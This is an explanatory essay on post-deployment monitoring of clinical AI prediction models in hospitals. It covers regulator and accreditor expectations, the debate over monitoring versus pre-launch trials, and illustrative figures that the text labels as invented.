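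In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, staff at most institutions described ad hoc monitoring. One informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first rule was to check each model once a year. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored models after launch in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found only a handful of studies that examined performance by race, sex or socioeconomic status. Those studies found that calibration drifted and false-alarm rates were unequal.

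### What regulators and accreditors expect

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance asks hospitals to monitor AI tools after launch and assess them for bias, but lets each hospital choose its own metrics and limits. A hospital could follow it with an annual check that includes too few patients to detect any realistic gap between patient groups.

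The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction models as medical devices. It lets manufacturers get approval in advance for planned updates, and the veterans' study is a good reason to include checks by patient group in these plans. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA.

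*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. The paper is about radiology, but the case is at least as strong for purchased EHR-based models. A vendor can combine results from all its customers, while a single hospital may wait years for enough patients.

### Can monitoring replace a trial?

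Some people want to rely more on monitoring and less on testing before launch. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues that the FDA's review before approval is not enough for AI devices, because some unpredictable behaviour appears only in use, and that poorly designed regulation could delay lifesaving products. It proposes targeted, low-cost surveillance after launch. The veterans' study supports part of this argument, since a trial in 2014 could not have predicted how the gaps would change by 2023.

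Gadhoumi and colleagues write that monitoring should come only after robust validation, to avoid repeating a cycle of unrealistic expectations and unintended harm. Bias mitigation methods are still far from robustly validated. Tseng and colleagues rated the evidence for 16 of them and found that 11 had only preliminary technical support and five had some clinical validation. None had been evaluated prospectively or used in care in a way that would count as evidence of implementation.

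Drug safety is the usual model for monitoring AI, and the comparison supports Gadhoumi's side. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* describes how researchers use observational data to look for a drug's side effects in larger and more varied populations after approval. By then, randomised trials have normally provided good evidence that the drug works, whereas a bias correction that goes straight into use has no such evidence.

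Monitoring is also a poor way to get that evidence later. A hospital could put the corrected ward alert into use and keep the original running silently for comparison. But when staff prevent a deterioration that only the corrected model flagged, the record shows no deterioration, and the original model's failure to flag the patient is counted as correct. In the invented silent run, both models flagged 42 of every 100 deteriorating patients in group B, the corrected model alone flagged 18 and the original alone flagged three. If staff prevent a fifth of the deteriorations that the corrected model flags, 88 remain on record. The corrected model flagged 48 of those and the original about 37, so the true gain of 15 points in sensitivity would appear as about 13. The comparison would be even less informative about deaths, because no patients would receive care under the original model.

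The more hospitals use a model, the more harm a fault can do before monitoring detects it. Suppose a faulty correction lowers sensitivity in group B by 10 points, and a hospital with 40,000 admissions a year takes 14 months to notice. Using the invented figures for staff response and treatment, one or two patients would die as a result. If a vendor sent the same correction to 300 such hospitals and each monitored it alone, about 400 patients would die. Testing before launch is therefore most important for widely sold models, and vendors are best placed to pay for it.

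Gadhoumi's order, with a trial before monitoring, can't apply to models already in use. Hospitals adopted many of these without checking them for bias, and delaying monitoring until after a trial would leave patients less protected. Hospitals can choose the order for a new correction. A silent run followed by random assignment to the old or new model would show whether the correction helps. The same software could then keep a small share of patients on the old model for as long as doctors are uncertain which model is better, making the trial part of the monitoring.
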